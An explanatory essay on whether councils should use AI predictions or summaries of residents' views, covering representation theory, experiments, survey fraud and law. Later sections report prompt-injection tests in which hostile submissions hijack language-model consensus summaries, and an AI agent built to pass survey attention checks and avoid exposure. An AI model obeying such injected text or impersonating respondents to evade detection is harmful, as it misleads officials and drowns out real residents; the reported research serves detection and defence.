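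Other tools could ask for corrections too. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest showing people their predicted rankings during a discussion so they can fix mistakes, and asking clarifying questions when the model's predictions are uncertain. Dembrane, a European product described in Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), transcribes small-group conversations and identifies themes while the participants are still in the room, so they can challenge its interpretation.

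A follow-up question takes a resident a minute or two to answer, and a city can limit the burden by asking only people whose answers conflict. But the city can't contact anonymous respondents later, so the program would have to ask them before they close the page.

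## Whether people accept the decision as theirs

Residents who can correct a program's reading of their answers have some control over what the council is told about their views, but they may have none if a model predicts their votes, however accurately. If the council builds a bus lane because a model calculated that most people want it, the residents who want the lane get it without having decided anything, and those who oppose it are overruled without a vote.

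### Likeness and authority

Long before anyone could simulate a voter, political theorists asked whether resembling people is enough to represent them. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin examines the idea that a parliament should mirror the nation. She grants that a good likeness gives information about people, but argues that it doesn't act for them and can't be held responsible. By the same reasoning, an accurate panel of synthetic residents would represent a city only by providing information about its people.

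Some theorists, beginning with Thomas Hobbes, define a political representative as someone whom others have authorised to act for them. Others define him as someone who must answer afterwards to the people he acted for. Pitkin objects that these definitions cover only how representation begins and ends. On her account, a representative acts in people's interests and responds to them while doing so. He needn't obey every instruction, but if he goes against their wishes he owes them a good explanation.

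Her discussion suggests a practical test for any person or system that speaks for residents, which is whether residents can appoint it, tell it what they want and correct it when it gets them wrong. A council that buys a model, runs it on old survey data and acts on the result gives residents none of these powers. Other designs do better. At the food charity, participants saw how often each model matched their answers and chose the one that would represent them. Gudiño-Rosero describes a similar arrangement for citizens, with many AI agents instead of a single AI politician for everyone. Each person would control their own agent and could adjust its profile and potentially let it vote for them. Residents could also authorise a method once, for example by voting to let a model settle traffic signal timings for a year.

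Niko Kolodny defends procedure for its own sake in *Rule Over None* (2014). He distinguishes a decision that matches a person's judgement from one that her judgement influenced. He argues that democracy matters because it gives everyone an equal opportunity for influence, and that people who have less say over shared rules are the inferiors of those who have more. On this view, a kind king's subjects are still his inferiors even if he always guesses what they would choose.

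A resident who answered forty survey questions about housing didn't know his answers would help decide on a bus lane, so he couldn't use them to influence that decision. A defender of prediction could reply that residents still influence the model, since different answers would have produced a different prediction. But the people who choose the model's data and word its question can influence the decision deliberately, so they have more say than he does.

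### When the model and the ballot agree

Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, and a model predicts that 5,500 of them favour a bus lane. The council also holds a vote, and 660 of the 1,200 people who take part support the lane. Both methods put support at 55%, and the lane goes ahead either way.

The vote gave the 540 people who voted against the lane a chance to change the outcome, though someone who cares only about the result might call the vote a waste of money. They knew the date in advance and could spend the weeks before it arguing with their neighbours. If 61 of the lane's supporters had changed their minds, the opponents would have won. If the council had relied on the model alone, the opponents might have heard about the lane only when the road works started.

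The council also had to hold the ballot to find out that the model agreed with it. If the council skips the next vote, it has to trust the model's record on earlier questions, which may have little to do with the new one.

Whether people accept a decision as theirs matters more for some decisions than others. Few people would want to vote on the timing of 114 sets of traffic lights, so they lose little if engineers and software decide it. They lose more when a proposal divides the town and the losing side would have campaigned if there had been a vote.

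### The case for counting the absent

In the example, 8,800 adults did not vote. Most other forms of participation attract fewer people than voting does. On average across 33 countries, 8% of people took part in a public consultation in the past year and 7% attended a town hall meeting, according to the OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026). When asked what prevents people like them from having a say, 21% of respondents mentioned a lack of time, 19% a lack of money and 18% distance from where politicians make decisions.

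A meeting that anyone may attend can therefore give a retired driver far more say than a cleaner who works nights. This is a defect by Kolodny's own standard, because the two don't have equal opportunity for influence. A model can count both people's preferences. If its result agrees with the ballot, as in the example, the council also has some evidence that the 1,200 voters weren't an unrepresentative minority.

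Edmund Burke, an eighteenth-century member of the British Parliament, used the term "virtual representation" for speaking on behalf of people who did not choose the speaker. Birmingham elected no members at the time, but on Burke's view, as Pitkin explains it, Bristol's members also spoke for the trading interest that Birmingham shared. Defenders of the 1765 Stamp Act told American colonists that Parliament represented them in this way too, but the colonists were not persuaded. In a 1792 letter supporting votes for Irish Catholics, Burke himself wrote that virtual representation cannot last long or be relied on without some basis in actual representation.

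A model of the cleaner might be based on more information about her than Bristol's members had about Birmingham. But Burke's condition still applies, because without real answers from people like her, nobody can tell whether the model represents their views.

Some philosophers deny that procedure has any value of its own. Richard Arneson argues in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004) that a system of government deserves support only for its results. This view would favour predicted votes over real ones if they led to fairer budgets. But it gives preference models only limited support, because they predict what residents want, and residents can want things that turn out badly for them. Someone who cares about outcomes would first ask whether the lane shortens journeys, and would use a traffic model to find out.

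### When they disagree

Now suppose that only 540 of the 1,200 voters support the lane and the other 660 vote it down, while the model still predicts 5,500 supporters in the whole town. If the model is right, 4,960 of the 8,800 people who didn't vote, or 56%, want the lane.

The council can partly check this if officials record who voted. The ballot is secret, but the model can predict the number of supporters among those 1,200 people, and the council can compare it with the actual count of 540. If the model also predicted 540, it was right about the voters' total, and its prediction that non-voters think differently deserves attention. If it predicted 660, it overstated support by ten percentage points. The same error across the town would put true support at 45%, as in the vote.

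Even if the model passes, building the lane would mean telling the people who won the vote that they had lost because of neighbours who didn't vote. Some of those neighbours couldn't vote, but others chose not to, and filling in their votes overrides that choice. The OECD reports that around 30% of people who skipped an activity such as voting or a consultation said they had simply chosen not to take part. The people who voted may also care more about the lane than those who didn't, and a count of predicted supporters does not measure how strongly anyone feels.

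Someone who thinks that only satisfying the most people matters would still build the lane. For Pitkin or Kolodny, the prediction would be a better reason to hold another vote than to build the lane. The council could post ballots to the districts that stayed away and extend the voting hours. If the absent residents do want the lane, they can then vote for it, and its opponents will have lost to other voters rather than to a prediction. The council would need to announce this rule before the first vote, or it would seem to be repeating the vote until it got the answer it wanted.

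### An experiment in which everyone lost

These arguments concern what people ought to accept, but Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested what people do accept. In their experiment on losers' consent, reported in *AI and Collective Decisions*, every decision went against the participant.

The 181 participants were crowd workers in the United States, recruited to include liberals, moderates and conservatives. They considered three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for domestic over foreign job applicants. About half first spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and their views on these subjects. GPT-4.1 read each transcript and predicted the person's support for each proposal on a scale from 0 to 100.

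A week later, the participants voted on the proposals. About half then saw a chart that showed each interviewee as a cartoon figure, arranged by predicted support. They had to open the profiles of three people with low, medium and high support, where they could read about relevant experiences and hear the people describe them. Finally, everybody saw a decision and answered questions about it.

| | Saw the chart | Did not see it |
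|---|---|---|
| Gave an interview | 42 people | 48 people |
| Gave no interview | 44 people | 47 people |

The next table shows the effects in standard deviations, with 90% confidence intervals. The effect of the chart is for people who gave no interview, and the effect of the interview is for people who saw no chart.

| | Effect of the chart | Effect of the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the decision | 0.71 (0.41 to 1.01) | Not significant |
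| Understanding of how it came about | 0.77 (0.47 to 1.07) | Not significant |
| Willingness to abide by it | 0.34 (0.04 to 0.64) | Not significant |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 (0.04 to 0.54) | 0.51 (0.25 to 0.76) |

An effect of 0.71 is large. If trust follows a bell curve, the average person who saw the chart trusted the decision more than about 76% of those who didn't see it. People's support for the proposals hardly changed, so the chart seems to have made them more willing to accept a decision that went against them.

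But the effect on trust was only about 0.18 among people who had given an interview, 0.53 smaller than among those who had not. The people whose words and predicted opinions appeared in the chart gained the least trust from seeing it. Fulay and colleagues suggest that they felt more invested and were more bothered by losing. This is a difficulty for a city that hopes to interview its residents and then show them the result.

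The interview made people feel heard but did not significantly raise their trust. It may still have had a small effect on trust, because a study with fewer than 50 people per group would miss an effect of a third of a standard deviation about half the time.

The model correctly predicted whether an interviewee would support or oppose a proposal 82% of the time. The interviewer had asked about the same subjects directly, so the model mostly had to identify opinions that interviewees had already given. Even so, it was wrong about an average of 16 of the 90 interviewees on each proposal. Those who saw the chart could correct their own position on it, which gave them a little of the control that Pitkin's account calls for.

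The decisions were fake, and the researchers arranged for every participant to lose. They showed each person a selection of real interviewees whose average predicted support went against that person's view, so a supporter of the $30 minimum wage saw a group that opposed it. One participant suspected that the percentages weren't real but felt reassured after recognising their own voice among the recordings. The chart raised people's trust in a result that the researchers had fixed beforehand, so a city can't take residents' trust as proof that its process is trustworthy.

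All four groups in Fulay and colleagues' experiment voted and saw a result presented as the majority's decision, so the experiment did not compare a predicted decision with a voted one. It supports showing people on the losing side who disagreed with them and why, which a city could also do after an ordinary ballot. Some participants wanted more than that. One complained that "the majority supported it" is not a reason, because it doesn't show whether the policy would be good for business.

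### Who stays away when AI runs the discussion

The participants in that experiment had signed up and were paid, but residents can ignore an invitation to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, studied whether residents are more likely to do so when AI is involved.

A February 2025 survey included 1,850 adults chosen to match the German population. Each read descriptions of six tasks in an online public discussion, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or selecting participants. AI tools performed the task in three of the descriptions, chosen at random, and humans performed it in the other three. After each description, people rated how interested they would be in joining such a discussion and how good they expected it to be.

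On a seven-point scale, interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task, and the share of people inclined to take part fell from 47.4% to 40.0%. Expected quality fell by 0.29 points, and the share who rated it above the midpoint fell from 56.9% to 47.5%. The researchers call this the AI penalty.

The penalty varied with people's views of AI. Their general attitude to technology made no difference.

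| Each extra point on a scale of | Penalty in interest | Penalty in expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI benefits society | 0.07 smaller | 0.10 smaller |
| Belief that AI can have human qualities, such as humour | 0.10 smaller | 0.12 smaller |
| Experience of using AI | 0.03 smaller | No significant change |
| Belief that AI is risky for society | 0.13 larger | 0.14 larger |

A person who scores two points above average on both the benefits and the human qualities of AI, and average otherwise, has an expected penalty in interest of 0.30 − 0.14 − 0.20 = −0.04. She would be about equally willing to join either kind of discussion. For someone two points above average on risk alone, the expected penalty is 0.56.

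An assembly run by AI could therefore lose people who worry about AI, as well as those assemblies usually miss. This would be especially damaging if the subject were AI, as it was in Snohomish County. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that the new divide cuts across the familiar ones, so demographic quotas wouldn't close it. A model could infer the worried residents' votes, but those residents would probably object to that the most.

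People were especially wary of using AI to summarise and organise what participants say, which is the work councils most want it to do. They rated AI and humans about equally for checking facts. Among 761 people who at least once showed no interest in an AI-run discussion, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

Nobody in the survey joined a discussion. In Tessler and colleagues' experiments, people who had used an AI mediator often preferred its statements to a human's. Both findings can hold, because someone might avoid an AI mediator that she would have liked. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch argue that the first reaction matters because taking part is voluntary. They also say democratic discussion should give people voice and recognition as well as produce good results.

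### The comparison still to be made

No published experiment seems to compare how people on the losing side of a decision react when some are told that a model predicted it and others are told that residents voted for it.

The nearest evidence is about whether a human or an AI makes the decision. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies of public attitudes, describes a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich. People saw AI decision-makers as less legitimate than human ones and consistently rejected AI that decided alone, but they were more accepting when AI supported a human. These results don't show how people feel about prediction itself, because either a human or an AI could use predicted votes or real ones.

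Voters have occasionally had the chance to authorise an AI. In Tama, a city of 150,000 near Tokyo, a candidate for mayor who promised to govern by AI received 4,013 votes in 2018. In 2022 the AI mayor received 516, according to Gudiño-Rosero. The novelty may have worn off, or the other candidates may have been better, so the fall is weak evidence of how voters regard AI in general.

A Finnish experiment should soon show more about how AI affects discussions, though it didn't involve predicted votes either. In April 2026, 470 students at the University of Turku met online in 86 small groups to recommend rules for using AI in their studies. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a two-by-two design that varied whether AI helped students learn about the subject and whether it helped them bring different viewpoints together. The researchers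 measured knowledge, attitudes, trust and the perceived quality of the discussion.

Findings on the effects of AI have not yet been published. The final report (Kulha, Leino and colleagues 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies*) gives only averages for all the groups together. On a scale from 0 to 10, students gave 9.0 for having enough opportunity to express their opinions, 8.4 for the fairness of the drafting and 7.8 for whether the results would influence the university. These scores are high, but because they combine all the groups, they can't show whether AI helped or hurt. The participants were also self-selected. About 4% of the university's 16,071 students volunteered, and 89% of those who took part gave the €80 payment as one of their reasons.

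The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could show every participant the same local decision, and vary whether it came from a prediction or a vote and whether the participant won or lost. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups takes about 175 people per group, or 700 for all four. The losers should include people whose own votes the model predicted wrongly, because they would have the best reason to reject the result.

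### Asked and then ignored

A council that asks people what they want can't count on them to accept its decision either. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) describes a 2025 survey of adults in 33 member countries, conducted mostly online with quotas to match each population. Only 32% thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. While 68% thought voting in elections had at least a moderate influence on what government does, 39% thought so of consultations and 35% of town hall meetings.

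Many people doubt that even a clear majority can change a policy. In the OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026), 39% of people thought the government would probably change a policy that most people opposed, and 41% thought it probably wouldn't. The share expecting a change has risen by three percentage points since 2023 in the countries with comparable data.

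The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that trust in national government is 47 percentage points higher among people who feel the political system gives them a say than among those who don't. Some of this gap probably arises because people who already trust the government assume it listens. Overall, only 31% feel they have a say. Switzerland, where voters decide national questions by referendum several times a year, is the only country in the survey where more than half do (65%).

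More opportunities to comment won't necessarily make people accept a decision as theirs. An earlier OECD chapter describes "tick-the-box" consultations, which governments hold to meet a legal requirement, and notes that participants often never learn what became of their views. It adds that AI can't fix a lack of connection between what people say and what officials decide. When the OECD survey asked people what stops them from having a say, the most common answer was that elected officials don't care what people like them want, a problem that summarizing their comments faster wouldn't solve.

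A resident who expects her comment to change nothing has no more reason to think that the council will act on a model's prediction, although she may feel that she loses little if the model replaces her comment. Everyone in town knows the result when a vote goes against the bus lane, but if a model predicts that residents oppose it, the council can build the lane anyway and never mention the prediction.

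## How each method can be manipulated

A council that dislikes a prediction can hide it or change the settings until it gets one it prefers. Participants can try to change results by answering dishonestly, and outsiders can try by posing as participants.

### Participants who misreport

In the food pantry example, 55 voters ranked the pantries A, B, C, D and 45 ranked them B, C, D, A. B won the Borda count. The 55 voters could have made A win by falsely submitting the ranking A, D, C, B, which puts A's strongest rival last.

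| Pantry | Points from honest rankings | Points if the 55 misreport |
|---|---|---|
| A | 165 | 165 |
| B | 245 | 135 |
| C | 145 | 145 |
| D | 45 | 155 |

A now wins, but D comes within ten points of A, although nobody truly ranks D above third. If 11 of the other voters had put D ahead of C, D would have won.

Changing the counting rule doesn't remove the incentive to misreport preferences. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that voters can sometimes gain by misreporting under any rule that picks a single winner without chance, as long as at least three options can win and no one voter decides alone. In most real votes, manipulation is hard because a voter has to guess how everyone else will vote to know which lie would help her.

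With virtual voters, a participant can give false answers when training the model that will vote for her. A pantry worker who wants more deliveries could choose, in every hypothetical comparison, the recipient that most resembles her own pantry. An hour of false answers would bias her model's vote on every donation. The accuracy test would not catch her, because it compares the model's predictions with more of her own answers. The charity might notice if it compared her model's weights with those of other pantry workers, but a difference could also reflect sincere disagreement.

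People can manipulate a model that learns from their behaviour by changing what they do. A resident who wants to save a bus route can ride it more often, but each trip takes time and she has to pay a fare. Complaining takes less time and money, so a city that ranks problems by the number of reports encourages residents to report the same problem repeatedly.

Liu and colleagues' correction for under-reporting reverses that incentive, because repeat reports lower its estimate of how many problems remain unreported. In the street light example, four extra reports about lights already on the list would cut the estimate for the second district from about 100 broken lights to about 41. Someone in the first district could file them to get the repair crew sent there instead. The city can make this harder by counting only one report per light from each account.

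### Comments that nobody wrote

In October 2023 the British health department consulted the public on smoking and youth vaping, including restrictions on disposable vapes. Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore found that 76% of the responses came from bots, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that the department flagged 90,835 of 118,756 responses. None of the flagged responses contained free text, almost all answered the same three multiple-choice questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed the restrictions.

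*How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) reports that 79.6% of valid responses supported the plans for disposable vapes. If all 27,921 genuine respondents answered that question, including the bot responses would have cut support to about 19%. The department excluded them and the ban went ahead. Maani and Gilmore could not independently check how the department flagged responses or find out who had sent them. News reports blamed AI, but a simple script could also have ticked the three boxes.

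The department could easily detect the fake responses because they were so alike. Language models can word each one differently, and close reading may not reveal that they are fake. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* is a study based on *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which members of the public question politicians and other guests. It found that people rated AI imitations of the debate contributions as more authentic than the real ones.

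Manipulation can be hard to confirm, as a case in Southern California shows. In 2025 the region's air quality agency received more than 20,000 comments opposing a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. According to Government Technology, they were sent through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. The agency's board rejected the rules 7 to 5, Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports. According to Planning Magazine, the agency asked about 175 of the people named as senders whether they had written the comments. Five replied, and three said they had not.

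Even if the five people who replied were typical, the share of false comments among the 20,000 could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. According to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), the agency did not conclude that AI had written the comments, and state lawmakers have asked California's attorney general to investigate. Using software to help a real opponent write a better letter is ordinary campaigning, but sending a letter in her name without her consent is fabrication. The two letters may be identical, so the agency has to ask her whether she consented. The agency is considering a system to verify that commenters are human, but it would not show whether they used their own names.

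Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the comment count on the American government's rulemaking website without writing extra comments. A commenter who attached a file could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe a test in which they raised one count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants when the true number was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site has since removed the question.

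American law gives agencies some protection because it requires them to consider the substance of comments, not their number, as *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out. If an agency reads comments for their arguments, a thousand copies of the same one do little harm beyond the time it takes to sort them. Manipulation becomes a danger again when software ranks themes by how many responses mention them, or when officials treat the total as a vote.

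### Machines that answer surveys

Surveys are a more attractive target than consultations because people treat survey results as a count. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completes online surveys by itself. It adopts a persona, stores its earlier answers, and imitates human reading times and typing errors. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions that careful people should get right. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that would have exposed it if completed because they are too hard for most people, such as writing computer code.

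It takes very few fake answers to change the result of a close poll. If 400 residents split 52% to 48% in favour of a bus lane, supporters lead by 16 people, so adding 17 fake opponents would reverse the result. Westwood made the same calculation for seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents, and between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed which candidate was ahead.

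This shows what an agent could do, but not how many are answering surveys. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on 211 people watched in person, several kinds of AI agent, and respondents from seven survey platforms. They kept the five that worked best. Only 2.4% of the people watched in person failed any of these, compared with 6% of respondents on the best platform and 41% on the worst, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been humans who pasted in text or looked up answers.

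The most effective test examined how respondents typed. It caught every agent that worked without human help, except one whose designer knew all the tests in advance. That agent was never detected, but it took 22.5 minutes and $6.23 to complete each survey, which paid participants $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could make money that way, but someone who wants to stop a bus lane isn't trying to make money. At that price, the 17 fake opponents would cost about $106, though their sender would also need 17 accounts and knowledge of the tests. Because knowing the tests makes them easier to evade, Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing them.

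Other researchers think the threat from AI is exaggerated. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found likely machine-written text in under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and in about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The survey company Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool. Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the tool. According to both studies, Mechanical Turk is much worse than the other platforms, so a council that buys a survey should care a lot about where its respondents come from.

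### Three ways to remove bogus respondents

Many false answers come from people who rush through surveys for the reward. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), the Pew Research Center tested three ways to remove these respondents from a survey of 11,114 American adults conducted just after the 2024 election.

Trap questions asked respondents whether they had done things they almost certainly hadn't, such as visiting the International Space Station. An automated prescreening service checked respondents' answers and devices before the survey began. The third method was to ask for respondents' names and addresses and keep only the people found in a national file of registered voters.

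| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | None | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Average gain for an answer from being listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Kamala Harris's lead over Donald Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

Honest people would almost never say yes to ten of those questions, and the order of the answers should hardly affect them. By these measures, trap questions and prescreening improved the data. The identity check made it worse, because about half of the respondents refused to give their details and most of those who refused seem to have been genuine. Only 3% of them said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a real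 voter, possibly someone else.

Trump won by about two points, but every method of removing false answers moved the survey further from that result, because removing them can't correct for an unrepresentative mix of real people. The genuine respondents leaned towards Harris, and the bogus ones had masked this by disproportionately claiming to have voted for the winner.

Trap questions, which ask whether respondents have done something impossible, will also be of limited use. Westwood's agent never claimed to have done such a thing, so the questions would catch careless humans but not the agent.

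An identity check makes more sense for a binding vote than for a survey. A city can stop people from voting more than once by checking each voter against its register of residents, and it can then separate the name from the ballot. It still has to expect some residents to stay away because they don't want to give their details.

### Harder to flood, easier to lean on

Pew Research Center's *Q&A* explains why its surveys are less exposed to manipulation. Pew picks home addresses at random and invites people by post, so people can't sign themselves up. Someone with five fake accounts on open survey sites could hypothetically earn $30,000 a month, whereas someone cheating on Pew's panel would earn about $22.

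Random invitation also hinders people motivated by the result rather than money. Suppose 100 campaigners live at different addresses in a town with 100,000 addresses. If they all respond on an open website and 200 other residents do too, the campaigners make up a third of the responses without faking any. If the council instead writes to 2,000 random addresses, about two campaigners will get a letter. If both reply, along with a tenth of the other recipients, they will make up about 1% of the responses. That is still ten times their share of the town, because they are keener to reply.

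The letter determines who may answer, but it can't ensure that those people write their own answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study in which 45% of participants, recruited through Prolific, copied or pasted on a page with an open question. This doesn't prove that they used AI, but if some residents let the same chatbot write for them, a council would get the chatbot's wording, and perhaps its opinions, from the people it had selected.

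A small panel is hard to flood, but each member has a lot of influence. In Snohomish County, a proposal needed 24 of 29 votes, so anyone who won over six members could block it. Winning over six participants in a deliberative poll of 500 would move the result by little more than one percentage point.

An assembly's organisers can withhold members' names until the final vote, which makes it harder for lobbyists to find the members. Secret voting also discourages bribes and threats, because someone who offers a member money or threatens her can't check how she voted. Neither measure protects against a persuasive member with an undisclosed interest in the outcome, so organisers should ask about such interests before the lottery.

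### Text that hijacks a summary

When a language model summarizes what people write, one participant can try to control the result. Gudiño-Rosero tested this with opinions from Tessler and colleagues' British experiments. He replaced one opinion in each group with hostile text addressed to the model, had seven fairly small language models write consensus statements, and counted how often a statement's position changed between for, against and unclear.

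The risk was greatest when opinion was finely balanced, which is also when an official most needs an accurate summary. Hostile text in favour of a proposal turned 79% of the statements that had taken no clear side into support, compared with 58% of those that had opposed it. Hostile text against a proposal turned 49% of the statements with no clear side into opposition, compared with 35% of the supportive ones.

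Gudiño-Rosero then added defences to one of the models, one after another:

| Defences in place | Statements whose position changed |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A detector that deletes suspicious submissions | 47.7% |
| The detector, plus a summary of each person's position and reasons | 41.6% |
| Both, plus training the model to count positions before it writes | 20.2% |

The detector found more than 99% of the hostile texts and deleted no genuine opinions, yet nearly half of the statements still changed. Much of the remaining error therefore probably arose because the model was poor at identifying the majority view, which would explain why training it to count helped most. The full set of defences also changed about 15% of statements when there was no attack. The hostile texts were of known kinds, so an attacker who studied the detector might get past it.

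The study didn't test the Habermas Machine, which gives people some protection by letting them rank the statements and criticise the winner. Gudiño-Rosero suggests similar checks, and also writing statements for small groups before combining them, so that a hostile text at first affects only one group's summary. A council can also ask a multiple-choice question and count the answers separately from the text. If 60% of residents tick "against" but the summary shows broad support, officials will know something is wrong.

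### What the operator can choose

The operator (the body that runs the process) can manipulate the result without fake residents or hostile text, because it chooses the model and its instructions or, in an assembly, the experts.

Westwood's agent shows how much one sentence of instructions can change synthetic respondents' answers. Its personas named China as America's main military rival 86% of the time, but only 12% of the time when he told the agent never to answer in a way that was negative towards China. In a question about the 2028 presidential election, the Republican candidate's share was 38% without such an instruction, 97% when the agent had to favour Republicans and 1% when it had to favour Democrats. The personas' stated party membership barely changed, so a council that checked only whether its personas matched the town's mix of parties would have missed the manipulation.

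Anyone who read those instructions would see the bias, but choices that look innocent can also change the result. Reversing the list of projects changed the outcome when language models voted in place of the Zurich students. Order also affects surveys of people. In Mercer's unscreened survey, 43% said that undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally when that answer came first, and 34% when it came second. The choice of screening method moved the presidential result from a tie to a seven-point lead.

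An operator with many reasonable model setups available can try them all. Suppose true support for the bus lane is 47%, and each setup gives an estimate that typically misses by four points in either direction. One setup has about a 23% chance of showing a majority. If the council tries ten setups whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one shows a majority is 92%. The council can then publish that one, and every choice behind it will look defensible. Fixing the setup before anyone sees a result can prevent this, as Verasight did when it froze its Senate forecasts five weeks before the election.

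Operators can steer an assembly by inviting a one-sided set of experts or by ruling out a subject, but they have to do it in front of the members. The Snohomish members who noticed such steering complained and were given their own appendix, whereas synthetic residents would not have objected to a biased prompt. Members can still miss things, especially an expert who was never invited or an option that no briefing mentioned.

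Once someone suspects steering, a model is easier to investigate than a panel. If the council publishes its instructions, data and model version, a critic can delete the suspicious sentence, run the model again and see how much the answer changes. Nobody can repeat the same three weekends with the same 29 people and different experts. The critic does need access to the same model, though, and a company may have changed or withdrawn it by the time the road works start.

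## Who answers for the decision

Suppose a resident of an English town relies on the parking bay outside the clinic. She would like faster buses, but not if the bay has to go. The council approves a bus lane that removes the bay, and the officers' report counts her among the lane's supporters. She wants to know who got her views wrong and how to put it right.

Her chances depend on how the mistake happened. The council may never have asked her and instead relied on a model that predicted 5,200 of the town's 10,000 adults support the lane. Or she may have answered a consultation and a program misread her reply.

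### A prediction about her

If the council used demographic personas, a resident has little to complain about as an individual. The model simulated the answers of women of her age in her district, and nobody recorded a view under her name. She can dispute the total, but she needs evidence about other residents to do so.

If the council used a digital twin or a virtual voter, it holds her earlier survey answers and the vote the model predicted from them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in an amended form, defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as predicting their "personal preferences". She can ask the council for a copy of her data, ask it to correct anything inaccurate and object to its use of the data. The council normally has a month to reply.

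It is less clear whether a wrong prediction is inaccurate data. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that opinions and assessments about a person can be her personal data, and that their accuracy depends on the purpose of collecting them. If a person opposes the lane, the entry "supports the lane" is inaccurate if it is meant to record what she wants, but "70% likely to support the lane" may accurately record the model's output. No court seems to have ruled on a predicted opinion of this kind.

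Even if she wins, the total only falls from 5,200 to 5,199. If the model made the same mistake about 300 of the clinic's patients, true support is 4,900, which is not a majority. To show that, she would have to challenge the model, but her rights of access and correction cover only the data about her.

### Software that decides and officials who sign

The GDPR is stricter about decisions that software makes alone. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that provide safeguards.

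*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that since 5 February 2026, people in Britain affected by a significant automated decision have had the right to learn about it, respond to it, get a human to intervene and contest it. These safeguards don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. Councillors who debate the lane and vote on it would probably count as meaningfully involved, even if the model's figure persuaded them.

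In the EU, a decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a human signs it. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. But a low score can lead a lender to refuse someone a loan, whereas a prediction about one of a town's 10,000 residents hardly affects whether the town gets a bus lane. A court would have to interpret the rule much more broadly to cover that resident.

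The EU rule may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under these amendments Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft from talks between member states appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The negotiations were still continuing in July (EDRi, *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not*, 2026).

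The EU's AI Act would probably not help her either. Its strictest duties, such as keeping logs and ensuring human oversight, apply to listed high-risk uses, including assessing claims for public benefits and influencing how people vote. For decisions based on most of the listed systems, the Act also gives people who suffer significant harm a right to an explanation. A model that estimates support for a bus lane does not obviously belong on the list. In any case, The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

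Another of the Act's rules is closer to her case. A body that publishes AI-generated text to inform people about a matter of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An EU council could therefore publish an AI-written summary without mentioning the AI if its officers checked the summary and took editorial responsibility for it.

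Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act obliges a council to ask residents what they want, so a council can handle its predictions in full compliance with both without consulting anyone.

### Did the council check its model?

In England, the resident could also argue that the council didn't take reasonable steps to get the information it needed before deciding, as public bodies must. The leading case, from 1976, concerned grammar schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep them, but the education secretary ordered it to go ahead with an earlier plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. He lost the case because he had not found out whether the council could manage without those teachers.

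Huq argues that if AI materially influences a decision, those steps should include checking whether the system is suitable and reliable. For the bus lane, an official might have to show that someone compared the model's predictions with direct answers from the town's residents. A supplier's figure for how accurately the model predicts votes in national elections would be a poor substitute.

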